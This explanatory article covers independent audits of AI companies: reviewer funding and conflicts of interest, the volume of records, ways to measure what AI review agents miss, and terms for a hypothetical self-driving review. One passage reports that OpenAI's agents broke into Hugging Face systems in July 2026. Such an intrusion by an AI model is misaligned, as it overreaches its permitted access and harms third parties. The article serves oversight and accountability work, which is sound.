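The contrast between the two companies also depends on the evaluator. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's risk report, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

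### Who chooses and who pays

The company being reviewed chose the reviewer in each of these arrangements. Even an unpaid reviewer has a reason to be gentle if they want to be invited back. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access to models and free use of them. Donors fund METR, and in August it reported commitments of about $71 million over six months. It can risk losing a company's goodwill more easily than a firm that depends on fees, but it still needs access to do its work.

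Anthropic will also pay Accenture, a consulting company, to evaluate its models. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it a further interest in reassuring results. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

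Brundage and colleagues suggest protections that could start before such a fund exists. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Anyone who moved from a developer to an auditor, or the reverse, would have to wait before working on audits involving their former employer.

### More records than people can read

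A team with full access can still miss most of the material. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argues that six people can't audit a leading AI company, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and still leave some unread. He compares them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks, an analogy Anthropic had already used.

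Investigators at OpenAI have already had more to read than they could manage. In July 2026, the company's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, went to OpenAI to investigate. They first had two days on site, and return visits brought the total to six. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". (Mother Jones, which reported these remarks, belongs to an organisation that is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the remarks are the researchers' own.)

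Reviewers will keep using AI agents because nobody can read millions of records, so they need to measure what the agents miss. Suppose the agents sort 100,000 records and flag 300 as suspicious. Reviewers who read those 300 will catch the false alarms but none of the misses, so they should also read a random sample of the unflagged records. If they read 300 of those and find nothing serious, then by the rule of three, up to 1% of the rest, or nearly 1,000 records, could still have serious problems.

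Reviewers can also plant invented incidents in the records. If the agents find 14 out of 20, they probably miss about three in ten incidents of that kind. This test is easy to run, but it covers only the kinds of incident that the reviewers thought to invent. A report that relies on AI agents should give both results, along with the share of the records that a person read.

### Terms to settle before the review

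The crosswalk company and the university team should agree on five terms before the team sees any data, because at that point neither side knows whom a strict rule will hurt.

The agreement should list the systems and records the team may examine, the dates, and what is off limits. It should let the team request more access when it finds something unexpected, and publish any refusal. METR has also proposed private interviews with staff, because an engineer is unlikely to criticise the braking software in front of a manager.

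The company should be able to redact only a short list of categories, such as source code, faces and unrepaired security flaws. "Confidential" is too broad a category because it covers everything the company hasn't published. The agreement should also name someone outside the company to settle disputes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use, provided there is a fixed deadline, but the city needs to know at once if the cars brake late.

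Reviewers should publish a note on what is missing from their report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside four companies, offers a useful model. METR states at the start that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. The note should also tell readers whether the missing material makes the system look better or worse, for example, "The company removed two test logs. They make the braking look worse than the rest of this report does."

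The company could pay a fixed fee to the city, which would choose the review team and pay it regardless of what it finds. Team members should disclose past work for the company and agree not to take a job there for a year or two.

The team should be free to publish its objections to the company's claim, the scope of the review and any redaction, and the company should be free to reply in the same document. Team members should also be able to record disagreements with each other. If two of them think that real pedestrians speed up more often than the simulated ones and the third does not, the city should read both opinions before it decides on the permit.
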